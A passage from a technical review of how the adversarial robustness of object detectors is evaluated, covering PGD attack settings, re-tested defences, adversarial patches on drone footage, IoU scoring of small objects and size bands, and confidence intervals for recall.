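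The sign function in PGD is one reason adding losses can weaken an attack. Suppose that raising a pixel's value would increase the class loss at a rate of 0.2 and reduce the box loss at a rate of 0.5. The sum is −0.3, so the attack lowers the pixel's value. This shifts the box a little further but makes the detector more certain of the class, which may keep the car detected.

DetecBench applies the same generic attack to every detector, using a loss between the predictions and the true boxes. But detectors define and weight the parts of their losses differently, so the same attack could mainly target classes on one detector and box positions on another, where it would do much less harm.

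An attack designed for one type of detector is not always stronger, though. DETR refines its boxes in several layers, each with its own loss during training, and Nazeri and colleagues built an attack that uses all of these losses. On COCO it beat their best PGD attack on two of the four detectors (last two columns of the earlier table). On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, it was weaker than PGD on all four. The attack penalises visible changes instead of using a fixed budget, so some of the difference may come from fainter changes.

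### Relative robustness

The Mannheim group defends its generic 20-step attacks by saying that DetecBench is meant to compare detectors, not to find each one's true worst case. Attacks designed for particular detectors would have to be adapted to each architecture, which would make the comparison less even.

This defence works only if the attack comes about equally close to the worst case on every detector, or if the gaps between detectors are large enough that the difference doesn't change their ranking. The results of Li and colleagues test this directly, and show that the defence fails when detectors are closely ranked. With the same budget, step count and step size, DN-DETR is the most robust of the three detectors when the attack uses the class loss, FCOS when it uses the box loss, and Faster R-CNN when it uses both.

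The group's own segmentation results contain another reversal. Under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than the other models. When the group then tried 40 steps with ε = 2/255, the mean IoU between predicted and true regions was 0.35% for Mask2Former and 3.8% for SegFormer. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes in its appendix that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack", but still describes it in the main text as more robust than the much larger InternImage.

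Mask2Former also faced an easier test than the other models. Each of their scores is the lowest under three segmentation attacks. Two of those attacks need a separate loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former does not provide, so the group could attack it only with PGD.

Larger differences are much more reliable. Li and colleagues also trained their three detectors with a ConvNeXt-T backbone instead of ResNet50, and AP50 under attack rose by 3.5 to 6.9 points in all nine combinations of detector and loss. This is good evidence that ConvNeXt-T does better under attack than ResNet50, even though none of the attacks is guaranteed to find the worst case. DetecBench's finding that transformer backbones do marginally better under attack than convolutional ones is much less certain, because the error from using one generic attack could easily be as large as the difference.

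### When every detector fails

An attack can also be too strong to be useful for comparing detectors. At ε = 4, the class-loss attack lowers the AP50 of ordinary Faster R-CNN, DN-DETR and FCOS to 0.1, 0.2 and 1.4, respectively. FCOS scores 14 times as high as Faster R-CNN, but all three are useless under this attack. Because of this floor effect, the remaining differences between scores give almost no information about robustness.

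The Mannheim group had this problem with its segmentation models. It describes the usual ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 as "simply too strong to analyze correlations". The ℓ₂ attack left many models with usable scores, and under that attack clean accuracy correlated strongly with robustness. The lack of correlation under the ℓ∞ attack was therefore not evidence that the two are unrelated.

DetecBench, which uses the same ℓ∞ budget, reports no clear link between a detector's clean accuracy and its robustness to attack. Some detectors with large backbones still score noticeably higher than the others under attack, so not every score is near the minimum, but the remaining scores could be too low to reveal a link. The comparison also lacks attack results for Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, the two detectors that did best on clean and corrupted images, because the group did not have enough computing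 time.

The remedy is to test several budgets. Here are two invented detectors with the same clean mAP:

| Budget ε | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A paper that reported only the score at ε = 8 would rank B slightly ahead of A. The full curve shows that A is far more robust to small changes. If a paper must report a single number, the budget at which mAP falls to half its clean value is more useful than the score at ε = 8. That budget is about 2.3 for A and 1 for B.

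The step size has to shrink with the budget. With DetecBench's step of 2.55 and a budget of 1, every step would move a pixel value to one edge of the permitted range or the other, never to a value in between. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds completely, and checking that a larger budget always makes the attack more successful. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so if a detector's score rises with the budget, the attack is faulty.

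### Gradients that lead nowhere

The rules for testing defences were developed after many published defences failed. Researchers would show that standard attacks failed against a new defence, and others would break it soon afterwards. The most common cause was gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient, for example by rounding pixel values. The score then stays high however many steps the attack takes, so the convergence curve is falsely reassuring.

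In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed SPSA, an attack that does not need the network's gradient. It adds a small random pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts the same pattern from another, and compares the network's losses on the two. It repeats this many times to estimate which way to move each pixel value, even where the true gradient is zero or erratic. Carlini and colleagues write that SPSA has broken many defences but has many settings that are difficult to tune.

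Attacks that don't use gradients have less information than PGD and should normally do less harm. If one does more harm, the gradient is probably masked. Carlini and colleagues suggest several similar checks. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, a direct attack should beat a transferred one, and any of these should beat random noise.

A test that passes these checks is adaptive only if the tester has also asked why the defence might work and aimed an attack at that mechanism, as Wang and colleagues did for ARMOR. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a recipe, because a useless defence could pass every item on it.

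The defender may still keep a small secret from an adaptive attacker, such as a new random number for each image. For an overhead detector, the secret could be where the tile borders fall. Shifting the borders by a new random offset in every frame would be fair as long as the attacker knows the range of offsets and can optimise over it. A fixed offset would protect much less, since an attacker who could query the detector might work it out.

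### From 41.5 to 0.7

Li and colleagues used stronger attacks to re-test three published defences for detectors. One of them, AARD, is a 2022 defence that trains part of the network to tell attacked images from clean ones. Its original paper reported an AP50 of 41.5 on PASCAL VOC under a class-loss attack with ε = 8. When Li and colleagues ran the published code and model with the same budget and changed only the step size, from ε to ε/4, AP50 fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD.

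An attack that takes large steps searches coarsely. If it starts from the clean image with a step size of 8 and a budget of 8, it can change each pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8. With a step size of 2 and the same budget, it can change each value by any of nine amounts. Li and colleagues found that AARD recognised attacked images only when the changes were large, so it missed a series of small ones. In DetecBench's notation, the attacks that produced the 41.5 and the 0.7 would have the same name.

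AARD's score on clean images might have raised suspicion. Its AP50 was 75.4, almost the same as the undefended SSD's 76.2, whereas the other defended versions of SSD fell to about 55.

Those other defences, MTD and CWAT, use adversarial training. MTD trains on attacks that raise either the class loss or the box loss of each object, whichever is larger. CWAT weights the losses so that common classes do not dominate. Neither defence collapsed in the re-test, but neither clearly beat plain adversarial training on the detector's ordinary loss:

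| Training of SSD | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The DIOR defence by Ci and colleagues has similar additions, and the right baseline for testing them is plain adversarial training with the same backbone and amount of training. A comparison with an undefended detector would not show that the additions help.

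Changing how the backbone was pretrained did help. Earlier defences started from a backbone trained on clean ImageNet photographs and introduced attacks only when training the detector. Li and colleagues started from a backbone that had already been trained to resist attacks on ImageNet. With plain adversarial training, this raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 on PASCAL VOC from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class-loss attack, and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. Training the detector ten times as long without such a backbone did not close the gap.

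The 32.2 is itself only an upper bound, and Li and colleagues tested their detectors with gradient attacks alone. But the detectors pass one of the checks for masking. On COCO, DN-DETR had an AP50 of 27.7 under a direct attack and at least 33.9 under attacks transferred from five other detectors. The direct attack should lower AP50 more if the gradient is useful. It is an open question whether robustness learned from ImageNet photographs helps as much on overhead images.

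### Scores by object size

DetecBench records mAP separately for small, medium and large objects. In its appendix, DetecBench compares these scores on clean images, in fog and in low light, but not under attack. It finds that they correlate strongly with overall mAP and uses this to justify analysing only the overall score.

That reasoning is sound for ranking detectors but not for judging how well they detect small objects. If three detectors had overall scores of 10, 20 and 30 and small-object scores of 1, 2 and 3, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, yet all three detectors would miss nearly every small object.

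Li and colleagues report AP under attack by object size for Faster R-CNN on COCO, before and after adversarial training with the robust backbone. They use the class-loss attack with ε = 4.

| Object size | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | Share of clean score kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.6 | 37% |
| Medium | 44.1 | 32.4 | 14.9 | 46% |
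| Large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 | 55% |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size follows the clean accuracy at that size. The sizes do rank in the same order on both measures, but small objects also lose a larger share of their score under attack. FCOS keeps 39% of its clean score on small objects and 55% on large ones, and DN-DETR keeps 42% and 54%. Measured in points, however, the loss is greater for large objects. The attack lowers Faster R-CNN's score by 18.5 points on large objects and 9.4 on small ones.

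In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks on older undefended detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, also lowered mAP by 10% to 20% more for small objects than for larger ones. The gap was smaller for newer detectors such as DETR and Grounding DINO.

The accuracy lost on clean images through adversarial training may matter even more for aerial detection. Adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP by 38% for small objects and by 23% for large ones, and the other two detectors showed a similar pattern. If the same happened on VisDrone, where most objects are small, clean AP would fall far more than COCO's overall average suggests.

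### The worst corruption and the average one

DetecBench uses a second measure for corruptions, the generalisation ability measure (GAM). GAM₃ is a detector's lowest mAP under any of 23 corruptions at severity 3, whereas mPC is an average. Fifteen of the corruptions are standard, and the other eight use estimated depth, so that fog, for example, is thicker further from the camera.

Every detector has a very low GAM₃. The group explains that detectors score reasonably under most corruptions but fail almost completely under a few, including fog and two kinds of depth-based motion blur. GAM₃ therefore has a floor effect of its own. The group reports the same findings when it uses averages instead, which suggests that the broad trends do not depend on those few corruptions.

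Unlike an average, a minimum can fall but never rise when a corruption is added to the list. The group left two kinds of video compression out of GAM₃ because it could not run them on every detector, and the detectors tested on them would have been at a disadvantage.

On DOTA-C, the minimum would be the zoom-blur score. ReDet, Oriented R-CNN, RoI Transformer and Rotated RetinaNet would rank in the same order as they do by mPC, but a buyer of satellite software would be choosing a detector by how well it handles zoom blur, which satellites do not produce.

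The minimum makes more sense for attacks than for weather, because an attacker can choose the most harmful corruption. An operator who uses a weighted average for everyday performance should still check the lowest realistic score, since an average can hide a complete failure. For example, a detector with an mAP of 45 under each of nine corruptions and zero in fog has a mean of 40.5.

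## EVD4UAV and the effect of object size

In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the targets to test whether a patch that hides a vehicle from a low-flying drone still hides it from a higher one.

EVD4UAV shows vehicles in Ohio and California, filmed from 50, 70 and 90 metres with the camera pointing almost straight down so that the roofs are visible. The dataset has 6,284 images of 1920×1080 pixels and 90,886 labelled vehicles. One table in the paper gives 10,051 images, but the counts for the three altitudes add up to 6,284. All vehicles count as one class, so mAP50 is the AP50 for that class.

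EVD4UAV trained Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOv8 on half of its images and tested them on the other half. Many images are frames taken one second apart, and the paper doesn't explain how it split them, so near-identical frames may have ended up in both halves. That would raise the detectors' scores on clean images.

For each detector, Sun and colleagues computed one patch and pasted it onto the centre of every roof. It measured 50×50 pixels at 50 metres, 40×40 at 70 and 30×30 at 90. These are the mAP50 scores:

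| Detector | Patch | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Random noise | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Computed on Faster R-CNN | 17.5 | 29.0 | 51.1 |
| DETR | None | 95.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| DETR | Random noise | 93.8 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| DETR | Computed on DETR | 50.7 | 73.9 | 87.5 |
| YOLOv8 | None | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| YOLOv8 | Random noise | 95.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
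| YOLOv8 | Computed on YOLOv8 | 33.7 | 10.0 | 74.5 |

Random noise lowers detection scores by at most about three points, so the optimised pattern causes nearly all of the loss. Under attack, all three detectors perform best at 90 metres, and Sun and colleagues conclude that none of their attacks works reliably at every altitude.

Altitude also changes which detector looks most robust. When detectors are ranked by their lowest mAP50 under any patch, YOLOv8 is narrowly first at 50 metres, with 33.7, and last at 70 metres, with 10.0. The patch computed on YOLOv8 lowers DETR's mAP50 at 50 metres to 31.3, which is lower than DETR's score under its own patch.

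The paper weights each altitude equally when it averages the scores under attack, which gives YOLOv8 a score of 39.4. But more than half of the vehicles are in the 90-metre images, and weighting by vehicle would give about 51. The paper's clean averages don't match an equal weighting, so they are not quite comparable with the averages under attack.

### A fixed patch on a shrinking car

A car's length in pixels is inversely proportional to the camera's altitude. If a car is L pixels long and the patch is p pixels wide, the patch covers a share of the car proportional to (p/L)². A patch of fixed pixel size therefore covers 1.96 times as much of the car at 70 metres as at 50, and 3.24 times as much at 90 metres as at 50.

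*Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) notes that earlier research found larger patches succeed more often. A test that fixes the patch's size in pixels could therefore make distant cars look easy to hide only because the patch is larger relative to the car.

Sun and colleagues used smaller patches at higher altitudes, which removes most of this problem. To cover the same share of a car as 50 pixels at 50 metres, a patch would need to be 35.7 pixels wide at 70 metres and 27.8 at 90. The actual patches were 40 and 30 pixels wide, so the share of the car they cover is about 25% and 17% larger than at 50 metres, if the zoom and the mix of vehicles stayed the same. The extra coverage may help explain why YOLOv8 does worst at 70 metres, but it can't explain why the attack is weakest at 90, where the patch also covers more of the car than at 50.

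The group also tried smaller patches computed on YOLOv8. Arranged by patch size, YOLOv8's scores look like this:

| Patch width | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 33.7 | – | – |
| 40 pixels | 34.7 | 10.0 | – |
| 30 pixels | 84.2 | 39.9 | 74.5 |
| 20 pixels | – | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| 10 pixels | – | – | 98.4 |

Each row shows a patch of fixed pixel size. When the altitude increases from 50 to 70 metres, the 40-pixel and 30-pixel patches both become much more effective, as expected from the geometry.

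A real attacker would use a printed sheet, which covers the same share of the roof at any altitude but fewer pixels from higher up. A sheet 40 pixels wide at 50 metres would be about 29 pixels wide at 70 metres and 22 at 90. The nearest results in the table for these widths are 34.7, 39.9 and 98.6, respectively. The sheet would therefore hide many cars at 50 and 70 metres but almost none at 90.

Loss of detail is one likely reason. Sun and colleagues resized the images to each detector's default input size when computing the white-box patches. For YOLOv8 that is usually 640 pixels, a third of the original width, so a 20-pixel patch shrinks to about 7 pixels. Something else must contribute, because the 30-pixel patch also works less well at 90 metres than at 70 despite covering more of each car. The images from different altitudes contain different vehicles and backgrounds, which may account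 for some of the difference.

No test can change the altitude while keeping both the patch's pixel width and its coverage constant. A tester could separate the effects of pixel width and coverage by pasting a coarse patch, such as a 30×30 pattern enlarged to 50×50, onto images taken from 50 metres. If the coarse patch worked as well as the detailed one, loss of detail would be unlikely to explain the weak results at 90 metres.

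Scaling the patch with each target, as Lian and colleagues did for AP-PA, keeps coverage constant but leaves fewer pixels for the pattern on a small target. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a single patch that works across a continuous range of sizes. The abstract reports a high success rate against YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and YOLOv5l on MAR20, a dataset of military aircraft. It gives no rates by size, and a high overall rate would not show that the patch works equally well at every size. If 90% of the aircraft were large and the patch hid only those, the overall rate would still be 90%.

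### What a four-pixel error costs

Object size affects the scoring as well as the attack. Take a square box of side s that an attack shifts sideways by d pixels. The shifted and true boxes share an area of s(s − d) and together cover s(s + d), so

IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

The largest shift that still passes an IoU threshold t is therefore

d = s (1 − t) / (1 + t)

This is a third of the box's side at a threshold of 0.5 and a seventh at 0.75.

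| Side of box | IoU after a 4-pixel shift | COCO thresholds passed, out of 10 | Largest shift at IoU 0.5 | Largest shift at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.43 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 pixels | 0.67 | 4 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 32 pixels | 0.78 | 6 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| 100 pixels | 0.92 | 9 | 33.3 | 14.3 |

A diagonal shift lowers IoU even more. In *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) show that a diagonal shift of one pixel leaves a 6×6-pixel box with an IoU of 0.53, and a shift of four pixels leaves it with 0.06. For a 36×36-pixel box, the same shifts give 0.90 and 0.65.

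AP50 and the averaged AP therefore react differently to small objects. Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around every object, and an attack shifts all the boxes sideways by two pixels. For 10-pixel objects, the IoU is 0.67, so AP50 stays at 100 but the averaged AP falls to 40. For 100-pixel objects, the IoU is 0.96 and neither score changes. If the shift grows to four pixels, AP50 drops to zero for the 10-pixel objects. For the 100-pixel objects, AP50 stays at 100 and the averaged AP falls to 90.

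AP for small objects can fall even when the detector still finds them, because their predicted boxes may have shifted. At 0.81 metres per pixel, a four-pixel shift is about three metres. That error would hardly matter to someone counting cars, but under AP50 a 10-pixel car would count as missed and its shifted box as a false detection.

Label errors can also lower AP. If an annotator places a 10-pixel box one pixel too far to the side, a perfect prediction has an IoU of only 0.82. It fails three of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, so averaged AP on objects labelled this way cannot exceed 70.

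Wang and colleagues propose a different measure of similarity, the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD). It treats each box as a two-dimensional bell curve. For two boxes of the same size whose centres are d pixels apart, it reduces to

NWD = exp(−d / C)

where C is a constant close to the average object size in the dataset. With C = 12.8, a four-pixel shift gives 0.73 for a box of any size. Wang and colleagues use NWD mainly to train detectors and remove duplicate boxes, and they still report ordinary AP.

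NWD would be an awkward replacement for IoU in scoring. Its value depends on C, so scores from datasets with different constants would not be comparable. It would also penalise a 10-pixel error equally for a 10-pixel box and a 100-pixel box, although the error matters much less for the larger one. In training, using NWD for all sizes can make the boxes around larger objects less accurate, according to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026). A simpler addition to AP would be the share of objects with a correctly labelled detection whose centre lies within, say, three metres of the true centre.

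### Losing the small vehicles but not the mAP

Averaging over classes can hide a large loss of small objects. Suppose an attack on DOTA version 1.0 lowers the AP for small vehicles from 0.75 to 0.15 and the AP for ships from 0.80 to 0.50, while the other 13 classes stay the same. The fall in mAP is

(0.60 + 0.30) / 15 = 0.06

But small vehicles and ships make up 101,407 of the 188,282 objects in that version, or 54%. If each class counts in proportion to its number of objects, the average AP falls by 0.24, four times as much. The gap is wider in later versions, for which Ding and colleagues labelled many more small vehicles:

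| DOTA version | Classes | Small vehicles | Ships | All objects | Fall in mAP | Fall weighted by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 48,891 | 52,516 | 188,282 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 242,276 | 62,258 | 402,089 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 1,235,658 | 251,883 | 1,793,658 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

Another option is to pool all detections into one ranking. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) does this with a score called AP-Pool. AP-Pool matches boxes to objects class by class, as usual, but then draws a single precision-recall curve for all classes, so every object has the same weight.

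Pooling has the opposite weakness to mAP. Like the classification success ratio, the pooled score would hardly change if an attack hid every helicopter.

A pooled score also depends on how confidence compares between classes. Suppose an attack halves the confidence of every small-vehicle detection, whether correct or false. The ranking within that class doesn't change, so neither does its AP. But correct detections of small vehicles may now rank below false detections of ships, which lowers the pooled score. The drop matters to an operator who applies one confidence threshold to all classes, but not to one who sets a threshold for each class.

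Neither average can replace a table of AP by class, before and after the attack. Such a table for DOTA 2.0 has 18 rows.

### Most objects in one band

AP-small should reveal such losses more directly, but COCO's size bands suit everyday photographs better than overhead images. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022), which introduces the SODA datasets, counts 278,846 objects of at most 1,024 pixels in DOTA's training and validation images, about 80% of the total. A detector's AP-small on DOTA therefore covers everything from a car of 12 pixels to a boat of 1,000 pixels.

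AP-small is also an average over the classes that have at least one small object. Most small objects in DOTA are small vehicles, but a class with five small objects can influence AP-small as much as one with hundreds of thousands. If an attack hides one of those five, the AP-small for that class may fall by about 20 points by chance.

Other datasets define size differently. The table shows five schemes and how each would classify a truck that measures 60×25 pixels:

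| Scheme | What it measures | Bands, in pixels | The truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | square root of area | below 32, 32–96, above 96 | medium |
| AI-TOD | square root of area | 2–8, 8–16, 16–32, 32–64 | medium |
| SODA | square root of area | up to 12, 12–20, 20–32, 32–45 | normal |
| DOTA paper | height of the upright box | 10–50, 50–300, above 300 | small or medium |
| Fog study of 2026 | square root of area | below 50, 50–90, above 90 | small |

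Under the DOTA paper's scheme, the truck is small if it points east and medium if it points north. AI-TOD is a dataset of overhead images whose objects average 12.8 pixels across, compared with 55.3 in DOTA and 99.5 in COCO. *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025) describes its size bands, which run from "very tiny" to "medium".

Resizing an image can also move an object into a different size band. *Adaptive Spectrum-Aware Feature Disentangled Network for Small Object Detection* (2026) resizes SODA image patches to 1200×1200 pixels before detection. If a patch was originally 800 pixels wide, a 24×24-pixel car becomes 36×36 pixels, which is too large for COCO's small band. In EVD4UAV, a 60×40-pixel car is medium in the original image, but shrinking the image to a third of its width reduces the car's area to about 270 pixels, which makes it small. Scorers should always assign bands from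 the original image, and papers should also report the scale of the detector's input.

Finer bands are a clear improvement. SODA's first three bands divide DOTA's small objects into groups of 114,045, 94,867 and 69,934, all large enough to score. The first limit, 12 pixels, is also convenient because a four-pixel sideways shift gives an object of that size an IoU of exactly 0.5. Smaller objects therefore fail AP50 after the same shift.

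### Small drones in fog

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, October 2026) shows how much reporting results by object size can add. The researchers added ten strengths of artificial fog to videos of flying drones and scored the detector YOLOv5m separately for small, medium and large targets. Unlike in aerial detection, the camera points up at drones instead of down from one.

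EVD4UAV sets its size limits at 50 and 90 pixels, arguing that COCO's limits would put nearly all the targets in one band. This is doubtful. The median target is 86 pixels across (93 in the test set), close to COCO's limit of 96 between medium and large, so both bands would probably be well filled. However, the detector received the images at a third of their original width. At that scale, the limits of 50 and 90 pixels become 17 and 30, and all of the study's small and medium targets would count as small under COCO's limits.

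The group expected fog to harm small targets most and concluded that the results do not support this. The table gives the averaged AP for the detector trained only on clear images, with the share of the clear score it lost:

| Fog | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| Lightest | 25.1 (−52%) | 33.4 (−36%) | 45.2 (−24%) |
| Third-lightest | 15.3 (−71%) | 16.5 (−69%) | 23.7 (−60%) |
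| Heaviest | 2.1 (−96%) | 0.9 (−98%) | 1.5 (−97%) |

The conclusion rests on the heaviest fog, in which the detector finds almost nothing of any size. In the lightest fog, small targets lose more than twice as large a share of their score as large ones. A second detector, trained on both clear and foggy images, keeps its score well above zero in thicker fog. In the sixth-lightest fog, it loses 46% of its score on small targets, 37% on medium ones and 18% on large ones. Even in the heaviest fog, it loses 87% on small targets, 85% on medium ones and 77% on large ones. The study's figures therefore support the original expectation wherever the detector still works.

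The way Levy Birkental and colleagues made the fog strengthens this reading. The fog is thickest at the centre of the image, where the larger targets cluster more tightly, so the larger targets had the harder test. But the results come from only 91 test videos, and a few unusual videos of distant drones could have a large effect on the small band. Only two test targets are below 10 pixels, and the group sensibly merged them into that band, so the study provides no evidence about targets as small as the cars in many satellite images.

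They also checked whether shrinking the images caused the losses on small targets. They ran the same detector at 1280×1280 pixels instead of 640×640, which doubles each target's width. Recall for small targets fell from 0.947 to 0.917 on clear images and from 0.624 to 0.517 in the third-lightest fog.

This does not rule out a loss of detail, because the detector had been trained only on 640-pixel images, and at 1280 pixels every target was twice its usual size. Levy Birkental and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. A proper check would be to train a second detector at 1280 pixels and compare the two, each at its own resolution.

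The study is a good model for attack tests in another respect, because it reports the average IoU of the detections that remain. This average stays near 0.75 at every fog level, so fog makes the detector miss drones but does not shift the boxes around the ones it still finds. If an attack paper reported this average for each size band, readers could tell whether the detector had missed small objects or only placed their boxes slightly wrong.

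### The missing AP-small

No published test of an overhead detector seems to report AP-small under a pixel attack. The papers on LGP, FFA, ADM and AdvYOLO do not, and DOTA-C does not split its results by object size, even for ordinary corruptions. The evidence that attacks lower scores proportionally more for small objects comes from everyday photographs in COCO.

Newer attack papers have not filled the gap. *ColorFD* (2026) tests a physical attack on DIOR aircraft that range from about 30×30 to 300×300 pixels, a hundredfold difference in area, but its stated metrics are an overall success rate and AP50. It sets patch ratios of 0.5 and 0.11 for AP-PA and another patch attack in the comparison. If both ratios refer to area, one patch covers more than four times as much of the aircraft as the other.

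A researcher could measure the effect of object size by running PGD on a detector trained on AI-TOD or SODA-A and publishing the scores for each size band. AI-TOD has 700,621 objects, although more than 88% are vehicles. SODA-A, the overhead half of SODA, has 872,069 objects with rotated boxes, and its small objects average 14.75 pixels across.

### Pixels, metres or altitude

Pixel bands group objects by how many pixels the detector has for each one, but an operator may care more about physical size. A coastguard, for example, wants to know whether an attack hides fishing boats or tankers. Grouping objects by length in metres would show this, but it requires the ground distance per pixel, which DOTA provides for only 30% of its images. Each length group would also mix easy and hard cases, since the same car covers far fewer pixels in some images than in others. The two groupings are most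 useful together, for example when recall for boats under 15 metres is reported for each pixel band.

Altitude is easy for a drone to record, and with a fixed camera it determines the ground distance per pixel. But it is a poor substitute for object size when cameras differ, because a zoom lens at 90 metres can show a larger car than a wide lens at 50. Altitude also affects more than size, since EVD4UAV has about twice as many vehicles per image at 90 metres as at 50. By the usual COCO categories, vehicle size hardly varies across the dataset's altitudes. Sun and colleagues limited the patch to 40% of the average vehicle's area, so even at 90 metres the average vehicle must cover more than 2,250 pixels, which makes it medium. EVD4UAV therefore tests the effect of altitude, but does not show what happens to vehicles of 10 or 20 pixels.

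### Recall with a count and an interval

Recall is easier to interpret by size than AP, whichever size bands are used. Every true object has a definite size, but AP also depends on false boxes, which match no object and which COCO's code assigns to bands by their own area. If an attack makes the detector draw a 40-pixel box around a 20-pixel car, the missed car counts against AP-small and the false box counts against AP-medium. Recall by true size reflects only the missed car, so the tester should report the number of false boxes separately.

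The results for each size band should also include the number of objects and a confidence interval. If a detector finds 16 of 27 tiny objects, its recall is 59%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 75%. If it found 1,600 of 2,700 and the objects were independent, the interval would be only about 57% to 61%.

Objects in overhead images are seldom statistically independent, because cars in the same car park share the same light and background. If the 2,700 objects came from 27 frames with 100 objects each, and the correlation within a frame were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 248 and the confidence interval would be about 53% to 65%.

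The bootstrap can handle this without a formula. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which draws 1,000 new samples from the test set, with replacement, and computes the score on each. The interval spans the middle 95% of those scores. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of medical images, found this percentile method the most robust of those it compared.

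For overhead images, the tester should resample whole frames rather than single objects or tiles, and keep the clean and attacked versions of each frame together. Each new sample then gives a clean recall, an attacked recall and their difference for every size band. The interval for the difference is usually narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest, because frames that are hard when clean also tend to be hard under attack.

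Such an interval covers only the choice of images, not the chance that a stronger attack would lower recall further.
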